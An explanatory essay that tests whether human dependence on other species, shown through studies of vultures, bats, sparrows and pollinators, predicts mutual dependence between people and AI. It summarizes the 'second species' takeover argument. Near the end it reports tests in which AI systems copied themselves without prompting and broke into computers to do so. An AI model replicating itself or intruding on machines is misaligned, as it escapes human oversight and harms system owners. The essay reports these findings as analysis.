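# Does human dependence on other species tell us anything about depending on AI?

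## What the analogy claims and how to test it

People dominate most of the animals and plants they live among, choosing which to breed, which to fence out and which to kill, but they would die without many other species. People eat crops and livestock, insects pollinate part of what farmers grow, and bacteria in the soil and the gut do chemical work that no human organ can do.

Some writers extend the observation that humans depend on other species to artificial intelligence. Samuel Butler drew a version of this comparison in an 1863 essay. The modern argument is that people and AI systems will also need each other, whichever of them ends up in charge. One example is enough to show that a dominant party can be dependent, but not that it will be, as the argument about AI requires.

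### Two readings

The comparison supports different conclusions depending on where AI goes in it. The first reading leaves people where they are now and puts AI among the species they use:

1. People dominate other species and still depend on many of them.
2. People will stand to AI systems as they now stand to those species, controlling them and living on what they supply.
3. Therefore people will depend on AI systems, and will suffer if those systems fail.

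The second reading gives AI the place that people hold today:

1. People dominate other species, still depend on many of them, and so have a reason to keep those species alive.
2. Powerful AI systems will stand to people as people now stand to those species.
3. Therefore powerful AI systems will depend on people, and will have a reason to keep people alive.

The first reading is a warning about human vulnerability, and the second is a reassurance about human safety. Neither conclusion follows from the other. A city could rely on AI to run its water and hospitals even if the AI could keep running without the city. AI systems might need human technicians for decades even if people could switch the systems off with little harm to themselves. Anyone who holds that people and AI "will depend on each other" is claiming dependence in both directions and needs an argument for each.

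Both readings appear in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?* by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. "Dependency is vulnerability," he writes, and illustrates this with an electromagnetic pulse, the burst from a nuclear explosion that destroys unprotected electronics. In 1924 only half of American households had electricity, so a pulse would not have been a catastrophe. A century later it would stop water pumps, farms and supply chains, causing mass death. Agüera y Arcas also holds that AI agents depend on people, wheat and cows even more than humans do. That is a reasonable description of current AI, but the second reading holds only if it stays true of far more powerful systems.

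The comparison with other species can also lead to a much grimmer conclusion. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out a well-known argument that humans control the world because of their superior cognitive abilities, that AI will surpass those abilities, and that humans will then lose control of the future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. It has the same structure as the second reading, with AI on top and people below, but its outlook is the opposite because it compares people to gorillas, which humans do not need, instead of wheat, which they do. A defender of the second reading therefore has to explain why AI would need people as people need wheat.

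AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them, and human dominance may come more from shared culture and stored knowledge than from individual brains. These objections weaken the inference from intelligence to dominance, so they also apply to the second reading, which assumes AI's dominance.

### The terms

A depends on B to the extent that A would lose something it needs if B were gone and nothing else could supply it. A village with a single well depends on that well. If a clean river also runs past the village, the village depends on the well far less, though the villagers drink as much water as before. Dominance is the power to decide what happens to another party, whether or not one also needs that party. A dog's owner, for example, decides when the dog eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds.

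A dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, is a narrower concept, a ranking among members of one species that settles who gives way in a conflict. Hens were the original example. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began at age ten to record which hens pecked which, and published the result in 1922. Biologists now define this sort of dominance as a pattern in repeated aggressive encounters between two individuals, where the same one keeps winning and the other yields instead of escalating.

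Farmers and wheat have no such encounters. Agüera y Arcas concludes in the Antikythera chapter that it makes little sense to apply the idea across species, and asks whether the farmer dominates the wheat or the wheat the farmer. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued that the wheat dominates the farmer, because agriculture deprived most people of their health and freedom for thousands of years. This is a fair objection to talk of a pecking order with humans or AI at the top. It is a weaker objection to dominance in the wider sense, since a farmer can plough the crop under and the crop can do nothing comparable to the farmer. Even between animals and people, the parallel is loose. "You want to be careful making one-to-one comparisons," the biologist Elizabeth Hobson warns in the University of Cincinnati's *Unlocking the mysteries of the pecking order* (2022).

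Ecologists sort relations between species by who gains:

| Relation | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate mutualism | Both, and at least one cannot live without the other | Figs and the wasps that pollinate them |
| Facultative mutualism | Both, and each can manage without the other | A honeybee and a lavender bush |
| Parasitism | One, at the other's expense | A tapeworm in a dog |
| Commensalism | One, with no effect on the other | A bird nesting in a large tree |

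Biologists count these gains in survival and offspring. By that measure chickens have benefited greatly from people, but, as Agüera y Arcas remarks, nobody considers chickens in battery cages big winners just because there are so many of them. So two species can both gain in this sense without both living well.

### Testing an analogy

In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. So the fact that wheat looks nothing like a computer program is not, by itself, an objection. An argument from analogy adds an inference. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives its form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): a known case resembles a new case in certain respects, and the known case has some further feature, so the new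 case has that feature too, or one like it.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out arguments from analogy in two columns. Her simplest example, which appears in Bartha (2015), *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is about whether there might be humans on the moon. Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only Earth has an atmosphere. Earth has humans, and Hesse put a question mark in the moon's column. Reading across the columns shows the likenesses and differences. Reading down a column shows the causes at work within each case, and here the argument fails, because the shape the moon shares with Earth does nothing to keep people alive, and the moon lacks the air they need.

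Hesse set three conditions for a good argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable features, the link between those features and the inferred one must be causal, and the new case must not be known to lack any essential feature of the known case. Bartha argues in an encyclopedia entry that these conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin knew of no causal link when he correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. Which features are essential also depends on what one is trying to infer. Bartha replaces the conditions with two tests. The known case must have a clear connection between the shared features and the result, and the new case must have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding.

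Counting similarities isn't enough to test an analogy, because a similarity can even weaken the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars today is frozen like Antarctica, whereas 3.5 billion years ago it was warmer. But the inference is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes it harder for life to exist.

Applied to the two readings, the columns look like this:

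| | Known case | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant party | People | People | AI systems |
| Supplier | Wheat, bees, soil bacteria | AI systems | People |
| Has the dominant party ever lived without the supplier? | Never | Yes, for nearly all of history | Not so far |
| Could it find a substitute? | For many species, no | In dispute | In dispute |
| Can the supplier refuse? | Not by choice | In dispute | Yes, if enough people act together |

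People depend on wheat and other crops because human bodies cannot make food from sunlight and nothing else could feed so many people affordably. Dominance plays no part in that explanation. A field mouse depends on plants as much as any farmer does, yet has no control over them. So if AI became dominant, that would not be evidence that it was dependent.

Some human dependence did grow alongside human control. Farming supported far denser populations, and city life let people specialise until few of them could feed themselves. The Antikythera chapter contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the forest naked and come out three days later with baskets of food. But this dependence came from specialisation, so the question for AI is whether powerful systems would specialise in a way that left essential jobs to people.

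Each reading also involves a different mismatch between the two cases. People have never lived without plants, but they lived without AI until very recently, so they would have to acquire any deep dependence on it, as they did with electricity. That could well happen, but our dependence on bees is no evidence that it will. The second reading has a problem like the cold on Mars. An AI able to take over the dominant place from people would presumably be very good at engineering and organisation. Those skills would make it more like people, but also better at replacing whatever people supply.

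The analogy still has some value. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them where they do not yet understand enough for anything better. Bartha distinguishes between showing that a claim deserves investigation and showing that it has some degree of probability, either of which an argument by analogy might do. The comparison with other species is enough to show that a claim about depending on AI deserves investigation.

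### Power and dependence

If dominance does not produce dependence, the reverse question remains, whether being needed gives a party any power. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the standard answer. Power, Emerson argued, is a property of a relation and never of a person alone; "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. The central equation is

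Pab = Dba

which reads: the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternatives. Emerson left the exact formula open, as something for measurement to settle.

A farmer might pay $20,000 a season for irrigation water that adds $90,000 to the value of the crop and is available from only one supplier. If the supplier cut the farmer off, the farmer would lose the $90,000 and save the $20,000, a net loss of $70,000. If the farmer stopped buying, the supplier could sell the same water to someone else for $15,000 and would lose only $5,000. Measured by these losses, the farmer's dependence is $70,000 and the supplier's is $5,000, so the supplier has a power advantage of $65,000 and could raise the price substantially.

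Suppose the farmer can now get the same water from a well for $25,000 a season. The crop needs as much water as before, but losing the supplier would cost the farmer only the extra $5,000, so the two sides are equally dependent on each other. If another buyer then offers the supplier $20,000, the supplier no longer depends on the farmer, and the farmer loses all bargaining power without having done anything differently.

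Emerson makes the same point with children. Two children who have only each other to play with will take turns. If a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, the child with the new friend slowly comes to dominate the other, though none of them necessarily understands why. The weaker party can respond by wanting less, by finding its own alternatives, by giving the stronger party status so that it values the relation more, or by joining with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. Emerson also suspected that scarcity explains much of what people call importance. For example, baseball teams may value a pitcher more than a centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find.

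The equation implies that bees have power over fruit growers, because growers depend on them, but bees have no power they could use. Emerson had in mind parties able to "grant or deny" what the other wants, and a bee cannot threaten to stop pollinating. Growers may look after bees out of foresight, but then the bees' safety depends on that foresight rather than on anything the bees can do. Biologists make a similar distinction within animal groups. Strauss and colleagues report a proposal to use the word "leverage" for the advantage that comes from controlling a resource nobody can take by force.

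An organism does not need a mind to withhold resources from a partner. Bean plants feed bacteria that live in nodules on their roots and supply nitrogen in return, and the plants give less to nodules that supply little. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, split the roots of bean plants in two, put an efficient strain of bacteria on one half and a mediocre strain on the other, and gave some plants nitrate, a ready-made source of nitrogen. The nitrate erased the difference in nodule size between the two strains, which suggests that the plants had become less discriminating. It also shrank the mediocre strain's energy reserves, so that strain may not have benefited from the change. More broadly, legumes typically put less into the partnership when the soil already holds plenty of nitrogen, though some species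 are exceptions. Emerson's account would predict this reduction when a substitute is available.

People, unlike bees, can refuse to cooperate, and sometimes it works. Frances Fox Piven, in a presidential address in the *American Sociological Review* (2008), asked why people without wealth, rank or weapons ever win anything, and pointed to cases such as the American mass strikes of the 1930s, which won a basic system of labour relations. Piven's answer is "interdependent power". The powerful rely on the cooperation of those below them. According to a summary in the International Sociological Association's *Public Sociology*, those below can exercise power by collectively disrupting that cooperation. They need to act together because an employer can usually replace one worker who stays at home. Piven adds that opponents cut back even these gains once the protests subsided. If AI systems needed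 human labour, people would have leverage only while enough of them could refuse together and nobody could force or replace them.

### What the disagreement turns on

Writers who accept all of this still disagree about what the analogy shows, and they part over three questions:

1. **Could AI systems get what people supply from some other source?** If they could, at a cost they could bear, the second reading fails, however much today's systems rely on human work.
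2. **How far do people already depend on AI?** The first reading is a forecast, and its strength depends on how much people would lose if the systems stopped, and how quickly they could go back to older methods.
3. **Does being needed lead to being treated well?** The second reading offers people survival for as long as they are useful. Whether it offers them anything more depends on what dominant parties have done with those they needed.

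## How far people depend on other species

Both readings assume that people depend on other species, which must be true in some sense because people eat. Comparing this with dependence on AI requires knowing which species people rely on, what they rely on them for, and how bad the effects were when one of those species disappeared.

### Energy in the food chain

Nearly all food starts with photosynthesis, in which plants and algae use sunlight to make sugar out of water and carbon dioxide. The energy in that sugar then passes along a food chain as one organism eats another. Ecologists number the steps in the chain as trophic levels. Plants are at level 1, animals that eat only plants are at level 2, and animals that eat other animals are higher.

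Most of the energy drops out at each step. A grasshopper burns much of what it digests just to move and stay alive, some of the grass passes through it undigested, and many grasshoppers die without anything catching them. The textbook rule is that about 10 per cent of the energy at one level ends up in the bodies of animals at the next. Starting from 10,000 units in plants, three steps leave 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 units:

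| Trophic level | Example | Units of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | 10,000 |
| 2 | Grasshoppers | 1,000 |
| 3 | Frogs | 100 |
| 4 | Snakes | 10 |

Ten per cent is a rough average, and actual values range from a few per cent to more than 20. The rule still explains why a landscape holds far more grasshoppers than snakes, and why a field of grain feeds many more people if they eat the grain themselves than if they feed it to cattle.

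In a food chain of grass, grasshoppers, frogs and snakes, dependence runs mostly one way. All three animals would starve if the grass died, but the grass would lose no energy if the snakes died. An animal at the top of a chain therefore depends on more species for energy than one near the bottom.

Plants that need animals usually need them for something other than energy. Many flowers need insects to carry pollen, and some trees need birds or mammals to spread their seeds. Predators can also protect plants by eating the animals that graze on them. After fur hunters killed most of the sea otters along the Pacific coast of North America, sea urchins multiplied in many places and stripped the kelp forests.

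People control more of the planet than any other animal, but they eat from near the bottom of the food chain. In *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2013) were the first to calculate humans' trophic level, or position in the food chain. Plants are at level 1, and an eater's level is one more than the average level of its food. For example, if a person gets 80 per cent of their diet from plants and 20 per cent from plant-eating animals, their food has an average level of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so that person's level is 2.2. The world average was 2.21, on a scale that runs to about 5 for top predators. This is the same level as the anchoveta, a small fish, and close to that of a pig. The human average has risen slowly as people have eaten more meat, but Bonhommeau and colleagues concluded that humans "cannot be considered apex predators".

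The biologist Peter Roopnarine objected in a letter titled *Humans are apex predators*, and Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues replied. Whether the title is right depends largely on what "apex predator" means, since people do not live mainly on other predators but hardly anything hunts them. For measuring dependence, the relevant fact is diet, and people eat mostly plants. Writers who imagine AI replacing people "at the top of the food chain" are therefore misdescribing the position people hold now.

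### What happened when species disappeared

Other species also do jobs for people without becoming food. The best evidence on those jobs comes from sudden losses of a species, which economists can treat as natural experiments if the losses occurred in some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Economists usually compare how that outcome changed in the two groups of places. If the death rate rose by three per thousand in places that lost a species and by one per thousand elsewhere over the same years, the estimated effect of the loss is two per thousand. This estimate is right only if the death rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

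India once had perhaps 50 million vultures, which farmers relied on to get rid of dead livestock. Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria they swallow. More than 95 per cent of India's vultures died in the second half of the 1990s. Nobody knew why until 2004, when researchers found that the birds' kidneys failed after they fed on cattle treated with diclofenac, a common painkiller. Farmers had begun giving it to livestock in 1994, after its patent expired and cheap generic versions became available.

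*The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates how the collapse in vulture numbers affected human death rates. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so the two economists used maps of the birds' ranges to identify the districts that had suited them. Death rates in these districts and the others followed similar trends until 1994. After that, rates in the vulture districts rose by an average of 4.7 per cent relative to the others, which implies about 104,000 additional deaths a year in a sample covering 430 million people. The gap had widened to about 1.4 deaths per 1,000 people by 2005, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

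Some evidence also shows how the deaths came about. Dogs and rats eat carcasses too, but they leave much of the flesh to rot and they spread disease. Sales of rabies vaccine climbed sharply after 1996. In urban areas that had lost their vultures, the amount of faecal bacteria in water more than doubled. A count in 2012 found more stray dogs in districts that had suited vultures, although those districts may always have had more dogs. One weakness is that the death records miss about half of all deaths. If that share stayed the same, it would not distort a comparison of changes, but if record-keeping improved only in the vulture districts, deaths there would appear to rise. Frank and Sudarshan got similar results after allowing for changes in each state, which makes that explanation less likely.

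Machines could have disposed of dead cows in place of the vultures. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of disposal plants would cost about $768 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the $69.4 billion value they place on the lives lost. Yet India has built very few such plants, and one machine in Delhi stood idle for years because nobody brought it any carcasses. A farmer who hauls a dead cow to a plant pays for the trip, but everyone who lives nearby benefits. India therefore depended less on vultures than on crops, since it could have afforded a substitute for the vultures, but people still died because nobody had put that substitute in place.

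American farmers, by contrast, quickly found a substitute for bats, but it had drawbacks. Insect-eating bats consume at least 40 per cent of their body weight in insects every night, including many crop pests. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease from Europe, appeared in New York State in 2006. It wakes bats during hibernation, when there is little for them to eat, and by 2010 it had killed an average of 73 per cent of the bats in infected populations.

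Frank, in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (2024), followed 1,185 counties in 27 states. The bat disease reached 245 of them. Insecticide use in the affected counties rose by 31.1 per cent, but crop revenue still fell by 28.9 per cent, which suggests that spraying only partly made up for the loss of the bats. Infant deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide rose by 7.9 per cent, or 1,334 additional deaths, while deaths from those two causes did not change. Frank concluded that the insecticides had harmed the babies, and estimated the total damage from 2006 to 2017 at $39.4 billion.

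In *Bats, bugs, and babies*, the toxicologists and statisticians Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) dispute Frank's finding about infant deaths. Frank linked the bat disease separately to insecticide use and to infant deaths, they point out, but never tested whether more babies died where farmers sprayed more. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because between the fourth and fifth years after the disease arrived, the estimated effect on insecticide use kept growing while the effect on infant deaths shrank. In most single years the effect on infant deaths was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it became statistically significant only when Frank pooled the years in pairs.

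Frank replied that any rival cause would have had to spread across the country on the same timetable as the fungus, and that too many different chemicals were involved for the data to show how deaths vary with the dose. In a second paper, *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (2025), Marx-Stoelting and colleagues answered that if insecticides were killing babies, deaths should rise with insecticide use, and the chemicals should be detectable in blood and tissue.

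The critics are right that the link from insecticide to infant deaths is missing. The link from bats to crops is better supported. The critics also doubt how well the arrival of the disease tracks the loss of bats, but Frank cites separate field experiments in which keeping bats away from plots of American corn increased leaf damage from moths by 56 to 68 per cent.

### Sparrows and the Chinese famine

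In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Four Pests Campaign against rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It included sparrows because they ate grain. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their young's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744 and had to import more after outbreaks of pests. Mao went ahead, and crowds smashed nests and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. Officials recorded two billion kills, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) reports that researchers doubt the number because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate.

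From 1959 to 1961, a famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. Historians had long suspected that the loss of sparrows contributed to it. Frank, Wang and colleagues tested this with harvest records from 610 rural counties in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). They took the records from local histories that county committees published in the 1990s, because officials at the time of the famine had inflated the national statistics. They combined modern sightings with climate and terrain data to estimate where sparrows had been common.

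Before the campaign, harvests in counties that suited sparrows followed the same path as harvests elsewhere, but afterwards they fell further. For each standard deviation increase in suitability, a typical-sized difference between counties, the drop was 5.3 per cent larger for rice and 8.7 per cent larger for wheat. Sweet potatoes did not suffer in the same way, which fits the theory because they grow underground, where locusts do less damage. However, nobody at the time kept systematic records of insect numbers, so the evidence for a plague of pests is indirect. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows accounted for 19.6 per cent of the food lost during the famine and about 1.95 million deaths, roughly 6.5 per cent of the total.

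The state's collection of grain from the countryside also contributed to those deaths. The state raised its demands on the counties where harvests were falling fastest, probably because officials expected bigger crops once the sparrows were gone. Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that the loss of the birds would have caused all these deaths without the grain collection. How much people suffer from losing a species therefore depends partly on how they organise their society.

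China's rice and wheat yields gradually recovered after the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests in 1960 and reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. India's vultures have not recovered, even though the government banned diclofenac for animals in 2006. Illegal use continued, and vultures reproduce slowly, starting at five years old and laying only one or two eggs a year.

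The vulture, bat and sparrow studies are not fully independent evidence, because Eyal Frank, an environmental economist at the University of Chicago, worked on all of them and they use the same kind of comparison. Together they are still good evidence that losing one group of animals can do serious harm, and that people may not discover how serious it is for decades.

### Pollination as partial dependence

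The evidence suggests that losing bees would do people serious harm, but far less than human extinction. Bees are probably the most famous example of an animal that people are said to need to survive. According to a popular saying, often wrongly credited to Albert Einstein, humanity would have four years to live if bees disappeared.

Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues reviewed 115 of the world's leading food crops in *Importance of pollinators in changing landscapes for world crops* (2007). Three-quarters of them (87) benefited from animal pollination, but those crops supplied only 35 per cent of the world's food by weight. Wheat, rice and maize, which feed most people, rely on wind or pollinate themselves.

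Even the 35 per cent overstates the dependence, because most of these crops would still produce something without pollinators. If they supply 35 of every 100 tonnes of food and would lose an average of 15 per cent of their yield, the total loss would be 35 × 0.15, or about 5 tonnes. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues did the calculation crop by crop in *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?* (2009) and estimated that total production would fall by 3 to 8 per cent if all animal pollination stopped.

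Pollinators affect nutrition as well as crop tonnage, because they do most for fruit, vegetables and nuts, which supply vitamins and protect against heart disease. *Pollinator Deficits, Food Consumption, and Consequences for Human Health* (2022), a modelling study by Matthew Smith and colleagues, estimates that the world already loses 3 to 5 per cent of its fruit, vegetables and nuts to a shortage of pollinators, and that the resulting poorer diets cause about 427,000 deaths a year. So people could survive without pollinators, but many would live shorter lives.

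People can also do some of the pollinating themselves. Nearly all vanilla grown outside its native Mexico depends on workers who pollinate each flower by hand, using a technique that Edmond Albius, an enslaved twelve-year-old boy, worked out on the island of Réunion in 1841. Apple growers in parts of Sichuan, China, hired workers to climb the trees and pollinate the blossoms with brushes, but many switched to other crops as wages rose. In 2017 a Japanese team pollinated lilies with a small drone carrying sticky horsehair, but pollinating a whole orchard would be far harder.

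Greenhouse tomato growers went the other way and replaced a machine with an insect. They used to shake the flowers with vibrating wands. In the late 1980s they found that commercially bred bumblebees pollinated the flowers better for less money, and most of them abandoned the wands. This kind of dependence is mild, because the growers could go back to wands if they lost the bees, and it lasts as long as the bees remain cheaper.

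### Replacing a whole ecosystem

Replacing one job that other species do for people is much easier than replacing all those jobs at once. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure of about 1.3 hectares in the Arizona desert, with a miniature rainforest, ocean and farm. They planned to live there for two years on air, water and food that the enclosure would recycle. Over the first sixteen months, oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air, and the managers had to pump in more.

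It took some time to find out why Biosphere 2, which had cost about $200 million, was losing oxygen. Bacteria in the rich farm soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete was absorbing much of it first. *Biosphere 2 and biodiversity* (1996), a review by the ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman, reports that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species in the enclosure had died out, as had all the pollinating insects.

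Biosphere 2 was a single attempt with an ambitious design, and later projects have done better by being simpler. In 2017 and 2018, crews in Beijing spent 370 days in a sealed habitat called Lunar Palace 1, which recycled about 98 per cent of its materials. But few people took part, and they still relied on living plants and microbes for food, air and waste treatment. The International Space Station makes oxygen from water by machine, but its food comes from Earth. Engineers have replaced several things other species do for people, but no human community has yet lived without other species.

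Economists have argued for half a century about how far built capital, such as machines and roads, can replace natural capital, such as forests, fish stocks and soils. Under weak sustainability, a view economists associate with Robert Solow, a society may run down its natural capital if it builds up enough of other kinds. Under strong sustainability, which Herman Daly defended, some natural capital has no replacement, and built capital may be useless without it, as a fishing fleet is when there are no fish.

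How much losing natural capital (N) reduces what people can produce (Y) depends on whether built capital (K) can replace it. If the two are perfect substitutes, then Y = K + N. If each is useless without the other, then Y is whichever is smaller, or Y = min(K, N). Suppose K and N both start at 10, and people then destroy 5 units of natural capital and build 5 more machines, so that K = 15 and N = 5. Under the first formula, Y stays at 20, but under the second it falls from 10 to 5 because the new machines contribute nothing.

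Neither formula fits every case. Wands can replace bees almost perfectly for pollinating tomatoes, but nothing yet replaces photosynthesis as a way to feed eight billion people. *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review that Partha Dasgupta led for the British Treasury, is closer to Daly's view. It treats the economy as part of nature and argues that people can substitute for natural capital only within limits. It also estimates that between 1992 and 2014 built capital per person doubled while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. A believer in weak sustainability could reply that people grew richer over those years anyway, though whether they can keep doing so depends on which parts of nature are lost next.

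Frank presents the bat study as a test of whether people replace lost natural services, and how well, because economists had assumed that they would but had not checked. Farmers did turn to insecticide, but it was a poor substitute for the bats. A substitute can have costs beyond its price, and some of them may fall on people who didn't choose it.

### Extinctions that people barely noticed

Many other species have disappeared without any obvious harm to people. Frank and Sudarshan note that 477 vertebrate species have become extinct in the wild since 1900, about a hundred times the natural rate. Over the same period, the human population more than quadrupled and life expectancy rose by decades. Before 1900, hunters had already wiped out the dodo, the great auk and Steller's sea cow. The passenger pigeon may once have been the most numerous bird in North America, with a population in the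 billions. The last one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, and American farming kept growing.

Some of these losses may have done harm that nobody measured. The human deaths linked to the loss of vultures came to light only because economists looked for them, using maps, death records and purchased data on drug sales. In 1998 the ecologist David Blockstein suggested that the passenger pigeons' extinction had contributed to Lyme disease, because the birds used to eat acorns that now feed the mice that infect ticks. This remains speculation and would be hard to test now.

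However, researchers do not choose their species at random. Frank and Sudarshan picked vultures partly because they are a keystone species, one whose removal can upset a whole ecosystem. We can infer little about the average beetle or frog from results for a keystone species. It would be a mistake to treat the 4.7 per cent rise in deaths as typical of extinctions, or the dodo as proof that they are harmless.

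People depend less on a species when others can do the same work, which ecologists call redundancy. A fungus that arrived in America on imported trees around 1900 killed some four billion American chestnuts, which had been among the most common trees in their forests. Families in the Appalachian mountains lost timber and a crop of nuts that they had sold and fed to their pigs. But oaks, maples and hickories filled the gaps, and they held the soil and shaded the streams as the chestnuts had. India's vultures had no good replacement, because the dogs and rats that took over the carcasses disposed of them badly.

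People depend mostly on the jobs other species do, such as turning sunlight into food, keeping insects down and clearing away the dead. They need the species that do these jobs as a group, but can often do without any one of them. Even wheat, which people have bred for some ten thousand years, matters because it is a cheap source of calories, and rice could cover part of its loss. The analogy's premise that people need other species is therefore true of the living world as a whole, but not of most individual species. Anyone who compares AI systems, or people, to the species that a dominant party needs has to name the job they would do and explain why nothing else could do it.

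## The view that people and AI will become interdependent

The fullest case for expecting people to depend on AI comes from Agüera y Arcas, who treats AI as the latest in a long series of mergers that made life more complex. He makes the argument in the last chapter of his book, which Antikythera publishes online, and in a public conversation with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. It has four steps:

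1. Dominance hierarchies settle quarrels within a species. They do not carry over to relations between species, so it is a mistake to ask whether people or AI will end up on top.
2. The largest changes in the history of life happened when separate things joined into larger wholes.
3. AI is another joining of this kind, between people and machines.
4. Earlier forms of life generally survive such changes, either inside the new wholes or beside them.

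Agüera y Arcas concludes that people and AI will live as parts of one larger system, each needing the other. Most of his evidence, though, is about people coming to need AI.

### Rank between species

In *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with Bratton, Agüera y Arcas describes the fear that AI will replace people as "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which he says makes sense among monkeys competing over a mate but not between different species. He calls dominance hierarchy a trick that lets aggressive animals live together without constant squabbling.

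However, *Effects of supplementary feeding on interspecific dominance hierarchies in garden birds* (2018) notes that biologists find rankings between species as well as within them. *Unfamiliarity generates costly aggression in interspecific avian dominance hierarchies* (2024) found that aggression at bird feeders was more likely between ecologically similar species, and that species unfamiliar with each other clashed more often and in a less orderly way. A farmer and a wheat plant have no ranking because, unlike two birds at the same feeder, they do not compete for anything.

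It matters whether people and AI would compete for the same things. Agüera y Arcas points out that AI systems have no use for food or romantic partners. They do need electricity, though, and data centres take it from the same grids as houses and factories. When Bratton brought up energy, Agüera y Arcas guessed that computing could become about a thousand times more efficient and that AI would help to make fusion power work. He also acknowledged that exponential growth in demand could cancel out the savings.

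One species can wipe out another without competing with it for rank. American hunters killed passenger pigeons by the million because they were good to eat and easy to sell. Someone who fears that AI will treat people the same way is not worried about rank.

### How mergers made complex life

The claim about mergers has much better support. In 1967 the American biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mitochondria have their own DNA and multiply by dividing in two, as bacteria do, and later genetic work confirmed their ancestry. More than 1.8 billion years ago, one of these bacteria began living inside an archaeon, a very different kind of microbe. Together they became the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up every animal, plant and fungus. When a merger like this creates a new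 kind of organism, biologists call it symbiogenesis.

Biologists disagree about how common such mergers are. Margulis came to believe that they produce most new species, which few biologists accept. Agüera y Arcas also thinks mergers happen constantly. His examples include the viral DNA that animals carry in their genomes, and termites, which can eat wood only because organisms in their guts digest it.

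Agüera y Arcas also draws on a computer experiment named bff, which starts with a large collection of short programs made of random characters. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and splits it in two again. The rules don't reward copying, yet after several million repetitions, programs that copy themselves usually take over. He argues that they form when smaller pieces of copying code combine. This is good evidence that mergers can build complexity without a designer, but it has little bearing on whether people and AI will merge.

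In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major evolutionary transitions", beginning with the first groups of molecules inside compartments and ending with human societies and language. They gave three marks of such a transition:

| Mark | How the eukaryotic cell shows it |
|---|---|
| Things that once replicated independently can now replicate only as part of a whole | Mitochondria cannot multiply outside a cell |
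| The parts divide the labour | Mitochondria release energy, and the nucleus holds most of the genes |
| New ways of storing and passing on information appear | The nucleus holds genes from both ancestors |

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) follows the biologist David Queller in separating egalitarian transitions, in which unrelated partners join, from fraternal ones, in which relatives stay together. The cells of an animal's body are relatives, and so are the members of an insect colony. A worker bee that has no young still passes on many of its genes through its mother's other offspring, so it has an evolutionary reason to cooperate. People and AI would have to cooperate without that reason. Among the paper's three standard examples, only the partners that formed the eukaryotic cell did so.

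### Where people and AI stand now

The first mark requires the parts to lose the ability to replicate alone. People lack this mark, because they have children without help from AI. AI systems are gaining the ability. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there, though the copies still ran on hardware that people had built. Gaining this ability could precede a merger, since the ancestor of mitochondria also lived freely at first, but it could equally lead to AI that doesn't need people.

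Agüera y Arcas could reply that this standard is too strict. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) points out that the last transition on the 1995 list fails it too, because people did not fuse into larger individuals when they acquired language. Agüera y Arcas uses a similarly loose standard when he counts farming, cities and steam power as transitions. He says that city dwellers could not survive alone, just as a cell could not survive outside the body. But city dwellers, unlike cells, can move to the country and learn to farm.

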